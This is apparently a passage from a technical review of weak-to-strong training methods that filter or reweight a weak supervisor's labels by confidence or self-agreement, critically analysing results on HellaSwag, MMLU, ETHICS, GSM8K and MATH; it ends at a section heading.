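A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group with correct labels and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

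Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on nearby groups but quickly got worse on the harder half. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

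Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated the value of easy data because they relied on human measures of difficulty, which barely correlate with what models find hard. Hase and colleagues included one model-based measure, but they divided the data into only three levels. A strict confidence cutoff is closer to Kordi and colleagues' experiment, because it keeps a narrow group of questions that a model finds easy. However, Kordi and colleagues used small training sets, of about 75 to 1,200 questions, and models that were already instruction-tuned, which may have left less room for improvement.

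### Later experiments on filtering

In 2024, the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also tested filtering on open models, but didn't repeat OpenAI's selection of the top 5% to 20%. The team trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the students outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models' scores allowed a comparison. The team then fitted simple classifiers to the weak labels, using the strong model's internal activations as input, and removed the labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. One classifier predicted each label from the 50 most similar examples, much as the cut statistic compares an example with its neighbours.

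All three versions of this filter did worse than training on all the labels, though they usually removed only 10% of them. A severe shortage of data is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The filter used the strong model's activations, not the supervisor's confidence, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's method. But it shows that a plausible filter can hurt performance even when it removes few examples.

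A closer test appears in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of the Anthropic project in which AI agents searched for better training methods. Two researchers tuned four existing methods by hand, including training on confident weak labels. The supervisor was a chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Qwen3 4B. The best of the four methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on data about which of two chat replies people prefer, so filtering by confidence recovered at most that much. The write-up doesn't give the cutoff.

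The agents found two methods that use confidence less strictly. One trains the student on the more confident half of the labels for two passes, then on all the labels for three more at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, which suggests that less confident labels can be useful once the student has learned from the better ones. The other method, which reached 0.75, keeps half the examples, balanced by class, and chooses them using a score that combines four measures. One of these favours labels with about 89% confidence over more certain ones, on the theory that very confident labels may reflect shortcuts.

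Both figures are probably higher than they would be on new data, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set without limit. Wen and colleagues don't report a run that stops after the confident half of the labels, so the benefit of adding the rest is unknown.

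## Keeping the more certain half of the labels on four tasks

OpenAI's filter discarded at least four-fifths of the labels. Guo and Yang used a much looser cutoff and kept the half of the questions on which the weak supervisor's answers varied least. Students trained on this half beat the unfiltered baseline in 14 of 16 comparisons. However, their training sets also contained several versions of each question, while the baseline's contained only one, which may explain part of the improvement.

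### How the filter works

Guo and Yang ran the experiment on HellaSwag, GSM8K, MMLU and ETHICS. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ETHICS has questions about whether a person's behaviour in a short story is morally acceptable. The supervisor labelled 5,000 questions for HellaSwag, 6,955 for ETHICS and about 3,700 for GSM8K. For MMLU, they used the official validation set, which has 1,540 questions according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).

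The filter then has four steps:

1. Make several versions of each question. On the three multiple-choice datasets, a simple rule changes the order of the options. On GSM8K, GPT-4o rewords the question without changing its meaning.
2. Have the supervisor answer every version. Answers match if they pick the same option, whatever letter it has in that version.
3. Compute the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they all agree and rises as they vary.
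4. Find the median entropy for the dataset and keep the questions at or below it.

The filter can keep more than half of the labels because many questions have exactly the same entropy. Five answers, as in Guo and Yang's example, can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different. If the supervisor gave the same answer every time on 60% of the questions, the median entropy would be 0 and the filter would keep all 60%.

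All versions of a retained question go into the training set, each with the supervisor's answer to that version. The answers are not combined by majority vote, so if four agree and one differs, the student trains on all five.

Entropy ranked the labels well. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose on all four datasets.

### Recovery with and without the filter

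Guo and Yang trained two filtered students in each case, because several versions of half the questions can add up to more examples than the original dataset had. The "full" student trained on every version of the retained questions. The "sampled" student trained on a random selection of those versions, as many as the original dataset had examples. The unfiltered baseline trained on one answer to each original question.

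The table gives the PGR for two students supervised by Llama 2 7B.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B: unfiltered | Llama 2 13B: sampled | Llama 2 13B: full | Llama 3 8B: unfiltered | Llama 3 8B: sampled | Llama 3 8B: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.205 | −0.011 | 0.485 | −0.165 | 0.442 | 0.667 |
| MMLU | 0.387 | 0.398 | 0.913 | 0.216 | 0.326 | 0.353 |
| ETHICS | −2.250 | 0.440 | −0.476 | −2.443 | 0.194 | 0.255 |
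| GSM8K | 0.239 | 0.434 | 0.239 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.237 |

Guo and Yang also used Llama 2 7B to supervise Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B. That makes 16 combinations of dataset and model pair. By accuracy, the sampled students and the full students each beat the baseline in 14 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. Accuracy is the safer measure here because a small gap between supervisor and ceiling makes some PGR values extreme.

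The sampled students beat the baseline by an average of 14.6 percentage points on ETHICS, but by an average of only 0.9 points on the other three datasets.

The GSM8K results provide little evidence about filtering. The prompt required the numerical answer before the explanation, so the models could not work through a problem before answering it. Llama 2 7B scored 5.8%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K in *MetaMath* (2023), a study of training data for mathematics. The 13B student's improvement from 6.2% to 6.5% amounts to about four of the 1,319 test questions.

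### The recovery on ETHICS

Llama 3 8B scored 60.5% on ETHICS without a filter, below its supervisor's 79.0%. The full filtered set raised its score to 80.9% and its PGR from −2.443 to 0.255. The other three model pairs also did badly without the filter, and the full filtered set raised their accuracy by 9 to 19 points.

Filtering may suit ETHICS because each question has only two possible answers, which can appear in only two orders. If the supervisor changes its answer when the order changes, one answer must be right and the other wrong. Such labels are exactly 50% accurate, and the student trains on the same story with contradictory labels. The filter removes these questions first.

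Wrong labels can't fully explain the baseline's poor performance, though. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have scored about 79%, but the baseline scored 60.5%. The result for Mistral 7B supervising Llama 3 8B is even harder to explain this way. By the effective-label formula, keeping the top half of a set of two-class labels can't help once more than about 85% of them are correct. Mistral 7B scored 89.4%, yet the sampled filter raised its student's accuracy from 66.9% to 82.9%. The unfiltered students probably had some other problem, such as sensitivity to the order of the options, which training on both orders could have reduced.

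### More examples at the same cutoff

The sampled and full students trained on data from the same retained questions, so comparing them tests the effect of the amount of training data at a single cutoff. The full student was more accurate in 11 of the 16 combinations, less accurate in four and tied in one. On average, it scored 0.6 points higher.

On HellaSwag, the full version beat the sampled version with all four model pairs, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. For the 13B student, the baseline scored 81.2%, the sampled version 80.0% and the full version 82.7%, so whether the cutoff appears to help or harm depends on which version is run.

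Results on the other datasets were less consistent. On MMLU, the full version was 5.4 points better for Llama 2 13B and 5.1 points worse for Mistral 7B. On ETHICS, the sampled version was better by only 0.2 points on average. ETHICS has just two possible orders, so its full set may have been little larger than the sampled one.

The extra examples are more versions of the same questions. Suppose there are 5,000 HellaSwag questions with five versions each, and the filter keeps exactly half of the questions. The full set then has 12,500 examples and the sampled set has 5,000, both drawn from the same 2,500 questions. The baseline also has 5,000 examples, but they come from 5,000 different questions.

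The full students also trained for longer. Guo and Yang made three passes through each training set in batches of 24, which in this example gives 625 updates for the sampled student and about 1,560 for the full one. The extra updates alone might account for some of the gain. The comparison doesn't show the effect of loosening the cutoff, which would instead add new questions with less reliable labels.

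The number of training examples also affects the PGR of the full students, because the ceiling model trained only on the original questions. With Mistral 7B as the supervisor on HellaSwag, the full student scored 90.0% and the ceiling model 89.1%, possibly because the student had more examples.

### What the extra versions may contribute

Sampling makes the number of examples equal, but the baseline is still trained without reordered or reworded questions. Guo and Yang did not report a run on all the questions with several versions of each and no filter, which would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of reordering and rewording.

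Reordering the options could help by itself. If the supervisor tends to choose option A when it is unsure, too many of the baseline's labels will be A, and the student may learn to favor A too. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied considerably with the position of the correct option, and that larger models were less affected. In the filtered set, the same answer appears under different letters, so a preference for one letter is less useful to the student.

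But training on several orders can also lower accuracy. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that two small models trained on eight reordered copies of each example gave more consistent answers, but their accuracy fell by between 1.0 and 8.4 points on two datasets. The copies reordered material in the prompt, such as retrieved documents, so reordering answer options may have a different effect.

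The evidence on rewording is also mixed. In *MetaMath*, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on reworded GSM8K questions raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 59.7%, but the training set had 80,000 examples instead of 7,473, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions. Burns and colleagues tested rewording in weak-to-strong training by having the strong student rephrase each input and penalising it for inconsistent predictions. This brought no improvement on the language tasks they tried.

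Guo and Yang's rewordings for GSM8K are a further complication because they were written by GPT-4o, which is much more capable than any of the models in the experiment. A clearer question might help the supervisor or the student, but someone supervising the most capable system available would have no stronger model to reword the questions.

### Reweighting instead of discarding

The same paper tests a second method, reliability reweighting, which keeps every question but gives less weight to answers that the supervisor rarely repeats. For an answer with share p, the weight is

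e^(p/0.2) / Σ e^(pₖ/0.2)

where the sum runs over the distinct answers to that question. The training procedure multiplies the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by this weight.

If all five answers agree, each has a weight of 1. If four agree and one differs, the four have a weight of 0.95 each and the other has 0.05. If all five differ, each has a weight of 0.2, so the question still has a fifth of the influence of one with unanimous answers. Reweighting thus suppresses a rare answer to a question where the supervisor is otherwise consistent, which the filter doesn't do, but it never removes a question completely.

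Guo and Yang again trained sampled and full versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the unfiltered baseline across the four model pairs, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Filtering, sampled | Reweighting, sampled | Filtering, full | Reweighting, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.6 | +3.0 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +2.9 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| ETHICS | +14.6 | +7.1 | +14.3 | +13.6 |
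| GSM8K | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |

With the full sets, filtering was more accurate in ten of the 16 combinations, reweighting was more accurate in five, and the two tied in one. Their average accuracy was almost the same. The split was clearer with the sampled sets, where filtering did better on HellaSwag and ETHICS and reweighting did better on MMLU for every model pair.

The ETHICS results help show what the extra versions contribute. The sampled reweighted students also saw several versions of the questions, and they gained 7.1 points without discarding any questions. As much as half of the filter's 14.6-point gain could therefore have come from the extra versions, or from something else that doesn't require discarding data. The remaining 7.5 points suggest that removing uncertain questions was useful in itself. Reweighting keeps these questions in training. When the supervisor gives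 a different answer for each of the two orders, both answers keep a weight of 0.5, although together they don't indicate which is right.

On MMLU, uncertain answers may be worth keeping because, with four options, even labels that are mostly wrong can be informative. The questions are also few and varied, with about 27 per subject. Keeping half would leave 13 or 14, and probably fewer in subjects where the supervisor is weak. Either reason would make discarding half of the questions harmful, but the experiments don't show which matters more.

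Extra data helped reweighting more than it helped filtering. The full version of reweighting beat the sampled version in 12 combinations, lost in three and tied in one, and its average advantage on ETHICS was 6.5 points. Part of the reason may be that reweighting learns slowly, since most of the weights on inconsistent answers are well below 1, which makes the updates smaller. Guo and Yang also warn that the method may converge more slowly.

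A later comparison favours weighting more clearly. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used weak models with at most half a billion parameters to judge which of two chat replies was better. They then trained students of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters on these judgements. Their weight is

2 × (1/(1 + e^−d) − 0.5)

where d is the difference between the weak model's scores for the two replies. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows, so a judgement that is no better than a coin flip has almost no influence.

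Afzali and colleagues compared this weighting with keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of the judgements. Weighting beat the better of the two cutoffs in all six combinations of dataset and model pair, by 0.6 to 10.6 points. The 30% cutoff was better than the 40% cutoff in four combinations and worse in two. They ran each setting once and did not measure PGR. Instead, they measured how often a separate reward model preferred the student's reply to one from the same model before preference training. Even so, the result suggests that filtering's advantage on ETHICS may come partly from the generous weights that Guo and Yang gave to uncertain answers, and that giving those answers less weight might have matched filtering without a cutoff.

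## Full sweeps on two mathematics benchmarks

Guo and Yang tested one cutoff on each task, while Shi and colleagues tested seven or eight on two mathematics benchmarks with two pairs of models. Recovery peaked at a cutoff of 70% in three of the four sweeps and at 30%, the loosest cutoff, in the fourth. But only one of the curves has a clear peak in the middle. In the other three, most of the improvement over the unfiltered baseline was already present at the loosest cutoff, and part of that improvement may come from how the team produced the labels.

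### How the labels get their scores

The weak supervisor Llama 3 8B Instruct labelled questions for the larger pretrained model Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat did the same for the pretrained DeepSeek 67B. The team kept a question if the most common answer among its ten sampled solutions had a self-agreement at or above the cutoff, then discarded solutions that contained no valid answer or didn't follow the step-by-step format.

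If seven of the ten solutions end in 42, the label is 42, its self-agreement is 70%, and the question passes every cutoff up to 70%. With ten samples, self-agreement can take only ten values, so the cutoffs from 30% to 100% cover every possibility except 10% and 20%. A 10% cutoff would keep every question with a valid answer. At cutoffs of 50% and below, two answers can tie for first place. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they break ties.

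Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how consistent the supervisor is. Suppose it gives its usual answer to a question 70% of the time. There is about a 35% chance that this answer will appear in six or fewer of the ten samples, in which case the question misses a 70% cutoff. Luck matters even more at the 100% cutoff, the strictest. If the supervisor gives the same answer 95% of the time, the question has a 91% chance of passing a 90% cutoff but only a 60% chance of passing a 100% cutoff.

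The scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the supervisor's choices are. The team set it to 0.6. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more and lower the self-agreement, so a 70% cutoff here isn't equivalent to a 70% cutoff at another temperature.

The student learns from a worked solution as well as the final answer, which turned out to be essential. When Shi and colleagues trained on final answers alone, the GSM8K student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6% under the same conditions. But the filter checks only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass if it ends in the most common answer.

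The questions come from pools that Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) put together for *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. The GSM8K pool has 7,000 questions. About 3,700 are from the benchmark's training set, and the rest are similar questions from another project. The MATH pool has 6,000 questions, half of those left after 500 were set aside for testing.

### The four curves

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by PGR in brackets, both in per cent.

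| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weak supervisor) | 74.8 (0) | 23.8 (0) | 48.4 (0) | 11.4 (0) |
| Correct solutions (strong ceiling) | 80.4 (100) | 33.2 (100) | 75.7 (100) | 19.6 (100) |
| Weak labels, unfiltered | 75.2 (7.2) | 27.2 (36.2) | 62.4 (51.4) | 16.8 (65.9) |
| 30% cutoff | 79.4 (82.2) | 27.2 (36.2) | 68.7 (74.4) | 21.2 (119.5) |
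| 40% cutoff | 79.5 (84.7) | 29.8 (63.8) | 71.0 (82.8) | 19.6 (100.0) |
| 50% cutoff | 79.0 (75.4) | 30.0 (66.0) | 69.7 (78.3) | 17.6 (75.6) |
| 60% cutoff | 80.1 (94.8) | 31.4 (80.9) | 70.4 (80.5) | 15.8 (53.7) |
| 70% cutoff | 80.3 (98.6) | 34.4 (112.8) | 71.1 (83.3) | 16.4 (61.0) |
| 80% cutoff | 80.1 (94.6) | 33.2 (100.0) | 69.1 (76.1) | 15.0 (43.9) |
| 90% cutoff | 80.1 (95.9) | 32.6 (93.6) | 68.4 (73.3) | 12.0 (7.3) |
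| 100% cutoff | 78.2 (60.4) | 22.6 (−12.8) | 67.6 (70.3) | not reported |

#### Llama 3 on GSM8K

Between the 60% and 90% cutoffs, the students' scores differ by at most three questions out of 1,319, so the peak at 70% is weak evidence that 70% is the best cutoff. When all ten solutions must agree, the student answers 26 fewer questions correctly than at the 90% cutoff. PGR falls from 95.9% to 60.4%, which looks dramatic because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 5.6 points. Even at this strictest cutoff, the student scores 3 points above the unfiltered baseline.

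#### Llama 3 on MATH

Accuracy here clearly peaks at a middle cutoff. It rises by 7.2 points between the 30% and 70% cutoffs, drops by 1.8 points by 90%, and then falls by 10 points at 100%. The student trained at the 100% cutoff does worse than the unfiltered baseline and slightly worse than its supervisor.

The 90% training set adds only the questions on which exactly one of the ten solutions gave a different answer to those in the 100% set. Labels with nine of ten votes are probably almost as accurate as unanimous ones, so label errors can't explain the fall. The student may have had too few questions or, as the next section discusses, the wrong mix of them.

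The student at the 100% cutoff may also have had too few updates. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 644 MATH solutions with correct final answers, all written by the small model Gemma 2B. The student scored 15.6%, compared with 10.0% when it trained on all 6,000 of Gemma's solutions. A few hundred good examples can be enough, but Yang and colleagues used batches of eight and three passes, or about 240 updates. Shi and colleagues used two passes in batches of 128, which would give only about ten updates with 644 examples. They don't report what Llama 3 70B scores before training, so it's unclear whether the student at the 100% cutoff learned something harmful or hardly learned anything.

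#### DeepSeek on GSM8K

This curve is nearly flat. All eight filtered students score between 67.6% and 71.1%, and the best, trained with a 70% cutoff, answers only two more questions correctly than the one trained with a 40% cutoff. Accuracy falls at each step after the 70% cutoff, but the total loss is 3.6 points, or 13 points of PGR.

#### DeepSeek on MATH

Recovery is highest at the loosest cutoff and falls almost continuously as the cutoff rises. At cutoffs of 60% and above, filtering is worse than no filtering. At 90%, the student answers only three more questions correctly than its supervisor.

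Recovered performance peaked at 30%, the lowest cutoff tested, so the true peak could be at 20% or 10%. The 30% cutoff also beat 40% and 50% on a larger MATH test, but that test didn't include lower cutoffs either. The paper doesn't explain why the result at 100% is missing. Perhaps too few questions passed that cutoff for a training run.

#### One cutoff for all four

Only the 40% and 50% cutoffs beat the unfiltered baseline in all four sweeps. The 70% cutoff has the largest average gain, just over 5 points compared with 4.6 for the 40% cutoff, but it scores 0.4 points below the baseline on MATH with DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best cutoff varies greatly between tasks, and leave choosing it automatically to future work.

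### What full recovery means here

For Llama 3, a PGR near 100% probably doesn't mean that weak labels brought out everything the strong model can do, because the ceilings are low. Yang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on GSM8K and MATH brought little benefit and sometimes did harm, which they attributed to unstable training. A few examples in the prompt were enough to bring out most of the model's ability, so they moved to a harder dataset.

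The weak supervisor can nearly reach these ceilings without further training if it votes over many answers. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) reports tests in which Llama 3 8B Instruct answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is scored. It scored 83.2% on GSM8K, above the 70B model's ceiling of 80.4%, and 33.0% on the 500 MATH questions, just below the ceiling of 33.2%. The prompts differ from those of Shi and colleagues, so the comparison is approximate. But a student that recovers the full gap in the Llama 3 sweeps may only have become as accurate as its supervisor is with majority voting.

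### Label accuracy and the number of labels kept

Shi and colleagues plot label accuracy against the cutoff but don't list the values. Accuracy rises steadily up to a 90% cutoff, the last one shown. They don't name the model or benchmark, but the plot probably shows Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K, because the vertical axis starts at 75% and that model scores 74.8% on the GSM8K test. The other three combinations of supervisor and benchmark score between 11% and 48%. There is no equivalent plot for MATH.

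The paper also doesn't report how many questions passed each cutoff, so readers can't tell whether a cutoff of 90% on MATH left the student with 2,000 questions or 200.

Figures for another model show that a stricter cutoff can make labels more accurate while keeping fewer of them. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B attempted each of 29,434 problems eight times. At least half of the attempts agreed on 91% of the problems, and the most common answer to those problems was right 87% of the time. A stricter cutoff of seven in eight would have kept 69% of the problems, and the published figures imply that about 93% of those labels were correct. The labels that the looser cutoff keeps but the stricter one would discard were right 69% of the time.

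Self-agreement can be much less informative when the questions are too hard for the supervisor. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Agreement didn't track correctness, and for the weaker model, higher agreement didn't mean higher accuracy. The mathematics questions are open-ended, so wrong solutions are less likely to agree by chance. But DeepSeek 7B Chat gets only about one in nine MATH questions right, so its self-agreement might separate good labels from bad ones poorly. A label-accuracy curve for the MATH sweep would have shown whether it did.

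Label accuracy also overstates the quality of the training data, because the student imitates the whole solution. Yang and colleagues kept GSM8K labels only when the weak and strong models reached the same final answer. Between 88% and 92% of these answers were correct, depending on the supervisor, but GPT-4o rated the reasoning as error-free in only 73% to 80% of the supervisors' solutions.

### The jump at the loosest cutoff

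The table divides each sweep's best gain over the baseline into two parts, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Sweep | From the unfiltered baseline to the 30% cutoff | From the 30% cutoff to the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | +4.2 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.0 | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | +6.3 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | +4.4 | 0.0 |

The most surprising jump is on GSM8K with Llama 3, where PGR rose from 7.2% to 82.2% with a 30% cutoff. That cutoff removes a question only if no answer came up more than twice in ten tries. There were probably few such questions, since Llama 3 8B Instruct gets about three-quarters of GSM8K questions right.

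For comparison, Yang and colleagues measured what a perfect filter would achieve on the same question pool. They trained Llama 2 70B on all the weak labels, and then only on those with correct final answers.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, all labels | Student, correct labels only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.2% | 29.0% | 46.4% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.8% | 42.4% | 54.2% | +11.8 |
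| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 61.3% | 67.6% | +6.2 |

The gain shrinks as the supervisor improves. Llama 3 8B Instruct is more accurate than all three of these supervisors, so one would expect even a perfect filter to add less than 6 points, though this is a rough guide because the students are different models. But a very loose cutoff added 4.2 points, which is too much to attribute to removing a few uncertain questions.

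#### Voting

The most likely explanation is that the baseline used different labels. Every filtered student trained on the most common of ten answers, while the baseline student probably trained on single answers. Shi and colleagues write only that the weak model generates answers and the strong model trains on them, without giving the number of samples or mentioning a vote. They introduce the ten samples as part of the filter.

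Voting can improve labels without discarding any questions. Suppose each solution to a question has a 60% chance of being right. The most common answer among ten solutions is then right about 73% of the time if all the wrong solutions give the same answer, and more than 99% of the time if they all give different ones. Voting can also make labels worse. If each solution has a 30% chance of being right and the wrong ones all agree, the vote is right only about 10% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the GPQA Diamond questions for one family of models and 66% for another.

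In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, a vote of eight answers raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.5% to 78.4% on GSM8K and from 17.8% to 30.0% on MATH. On the scale that Shi and colleagues use, 78.4% on GSM8K corresponds to a PGR of about 65%. A student that only matched the accuracy of the voted labels would therefore show most of the observed jump, even if the cutoff removed no labels.

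Voting may have a smaller effect on a student than this, because a student that trains on single answers can already gain some of the benefit of a vote. It trains on thousands of answers, so random errors partly cancel out. At test time, it writes its most likely solution, which tends to give the answer that the supervisor reaches most often.

The MATH results for Llama 3 support this more cautious view. Voting helps the supervisor most on this benchmark, but the unfiltered baseline and the student at the 30% cutoff both scored 27.2%. Either the baseline labels were already voted answers, or voting and a loose filter did not change the student's score.

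A reporting error is another possibility. The paper's main text gives the baseline as 18.2%, which would mean a jump of 9 points and a PGR of −60%. But the same sentence gives the PGR as 36.17%, which matches a baseline of 27.2%, so 18.2% is probably the mistake. However, the comparison with final-answer training appears to contain a copying error, since the supervisor and ceiling scores for MATH are identical to those for GSM8K. The exact tie at 27.2% may therefore be a copying error too.

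#### Format checks

The filtered students' training data also went through the fifth step, which removes solutions with no valid answer or the wrong format. Shi and colleagues don't mention such a check for the baseline. If the baseline's training data included solutions without a final answer, the student may have learned to leave out the answer sometimes, and automatic scoring would mark those solutions wrong.

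Format can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 5.8% on MATH with no examples in its prompt and 17.8% with a few, probably in part because the examples showed how to write the answer. Shi and colleagues also found that the same model did worse than they expected without an example, so they added one to its prompt.

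#### A check on tasks without voting

The published version of the paper includes short sweeps on two classification tasks, PAWS, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, and the justice part of ETHICS. The confidence score is the supervisor's class probability. There are no votes or worked solutions to check, so the filtered and unfiltered students differ only in which questions they see. The supervisor was Qwen 1.8B, and the students were Qwen 7B and 14B.

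Shi and colleagues tried cutoffs of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. All 16 filtered students scored between 0.5 points below their baseline and 1.0 above it. On SciQ, Shi and colleagues tried only a 60% cutoff, which added 0.4 points for the 7B student and 0.8 for the 14B one. None of these changes came close to the jumps of 4 to 6 points on mathematics.

This fits the idea that voting and format checks caused much of the jump, but doesn't prove it. The classification supervisors were 71% to 90% accurate, so PAWS and SciQ had fewer errors to remove than most of the mathematics runs. A wrong one-word label also does less damage than a page of faulty reasoning that the student has to imitate.

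#### The missing run

Training one more student per sweep would show how much the cutoff itself contributes to the jump. This student would train on the most common answer to every question, with the same format checks but no minimum self-agreement. In this setup, that is the same as a 10% cutoff and needs no new labels. It would also show whether recovery on MATH with DeepSeek keeps rising as the cutoff drops below 30%.

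The gains from the 30% cutoff to the best one are better evidence about stricter filtering than the gains over the baseline, because students at every cutoff the team tested trained on voted labels that had passed the same checks. By that measure, only Llama 3 on MATH benefits greatly from raising the cutoff.

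## What strict cutoffs discard, and what happens when it is relabelled

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in recovered performance at strict cutoffs to the discarded questions. A weak supervisor is most confident about easy questions on common topics, so a strict cutoff leaves the student with little else to learn from. To test this explanation, they had the trained student answer the discarded questions and added its confident answers to the training set. Accuracy rose in 40 of 60 runs, but fell in 11 of 15 on MATH with Llama 3. They didn't try relabelling after a 90% or 100% cutoff, where performance fell most steeply in their sweeps.

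### Easier questions and fewer topics

Average difficulty on MATH fell from 3.48 to 2.66 because levels 4 and 5 lost share to levels 1 and 2. The mix of topics also changed, with smaller topics usually losing the most. Questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% of the training set to 4.31%, so they were about 37% as likely as other questions to pass the stricter cutoff.

These measurements show only a correlation, because the training set and the number of updates also shrink as the cutoff rises. The timing also doesn't fit a gradual loss of difficulty especially well. With Llama 3 on MATH, accuracy rose up to the 70% cutoff, presumably while the questions were already getting easier, and most of the later fall came between 90% and 100%. A sudden shortage of examples or updates would explain that fall at least as well.

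Training on easier questions doesn't always hurt the student. OpenAI's large students often did well when trained on easy questions with correct labels. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their best filter chose easier puzzles than random selection did but produced better students.

### Relabelling the discarded questions

Changing the training set gives stronger evidence than describing it. Shi and colleagues added a second stage to their method:

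1. Train the strong model on the weak labels that pass the first cutoff, as in the sweeps.
2. Have this student answer each discarded question repeatedly.
3. Keep the answers whose self-agreement reaches a second cutoff, and add them to the weak labels from step 1.
4. Train the original strong model again, from its pretrained state, on the combined set.

The student usually outperforms its supervisor by the end of step 1, so it should be able to answer some questions the supervisor could not.

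The team tried between four and six second cutoffs for each first cutoff. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after relabelling.

| Sweep | First cutoff | Before | Best run after | Average after | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 4 of 4 |
| | 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 4 of 4 |
| | 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 4 of 4 |
| | 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 4 of 4 |
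| Llama 3, MATH | 60% | 31.4 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 2 of 6 |
| | 70% | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.4 | 1 of 5 |
| | 80% | 33.2 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 40% | 71.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 3 of 4 |
| | 60% | 70.4 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 1 of 4 |
| | 70% | 71.1 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 4 of 4 |
| | 80% | 69.1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 4 of 4 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 30% | 21.2 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 2 of 5 |
| | 40% | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 2 of 4 |
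| | 50% | 17.6 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 4 of 4 |

#### The choice of the second cutoff

Shi and colleagues write that relabelling consistently improves performance. The best relabelled run does beat the original in every row, but they chose that run by its test score. If relabelling had no effect and scores varied only by chance, the best of four new runs would still beat the original about 80% of the time.

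The averages avoid this bias. On GSM8K, the average after relabelling is higher than the original score in all eight rows, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On MATH, it is lower in five of the six rows, usually by about a point. The average may be too harsh a measure, since it includes badly chosen second cutoffs. With Llama 3 on MATH and a first cutoff of 60%, accuracy after relabelling ranged from 27.0% to 32.4%. But someone with no correct answers to test against wouldn't know which second cutoff to avoid.

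#### Where relabelling helped most

The largest gain from relabelling was for DeepSeek on MATH with a first cutoff of 50%. That cutoff was too strict, since raising it from 30% to 50% in the original sweep had lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Relabelling helped at all four second cutoffs, and the best of them recovered 3.0 of those points, raising PGR from 75.6% to 112.2%. Accuracy also rose on a larger MATH test, from 16.8% to between 18.4% and 20.5%, so the small size of the first test doesn't explain the gain.

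Relabelling also made the first cutoff matter less in this sweep. The scores at the 30%, 40% and 50% cutoffs spanned 3.6 points before relabelling, and the best scores afterwards spanned 1.4 points.

This pattern would be expected if the discarded questions were valuable. DeepSeek on GSM8K also fits, because its largest average gain from relabelling came at the 80% cutoff, after accuracy had started to fall. Llama 3 on MATH does not fit, because relabelling lowered its average score by a point at the 80% cutoff, which was also past the peak.

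A better test would start from the 100% cutoff with Llama 3 on MATH. If missing questions caused the collapse there, restoring them should largely reverse it. The student from that run might be too weak to label the questions well, but the student from the 90% cutoff could label them instead.

Even where relabelling helps, it changes several things at once. The combined set has more examples, so two passes through it take more updates. The strong model also wrote the new solutions, which may be clearer than the supervisor's. To show that difficulty or topic matters, the team would also need to add the same number of new easy questions, answered by the same strong model, and compare the results.

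### Adding the new answers without a filter

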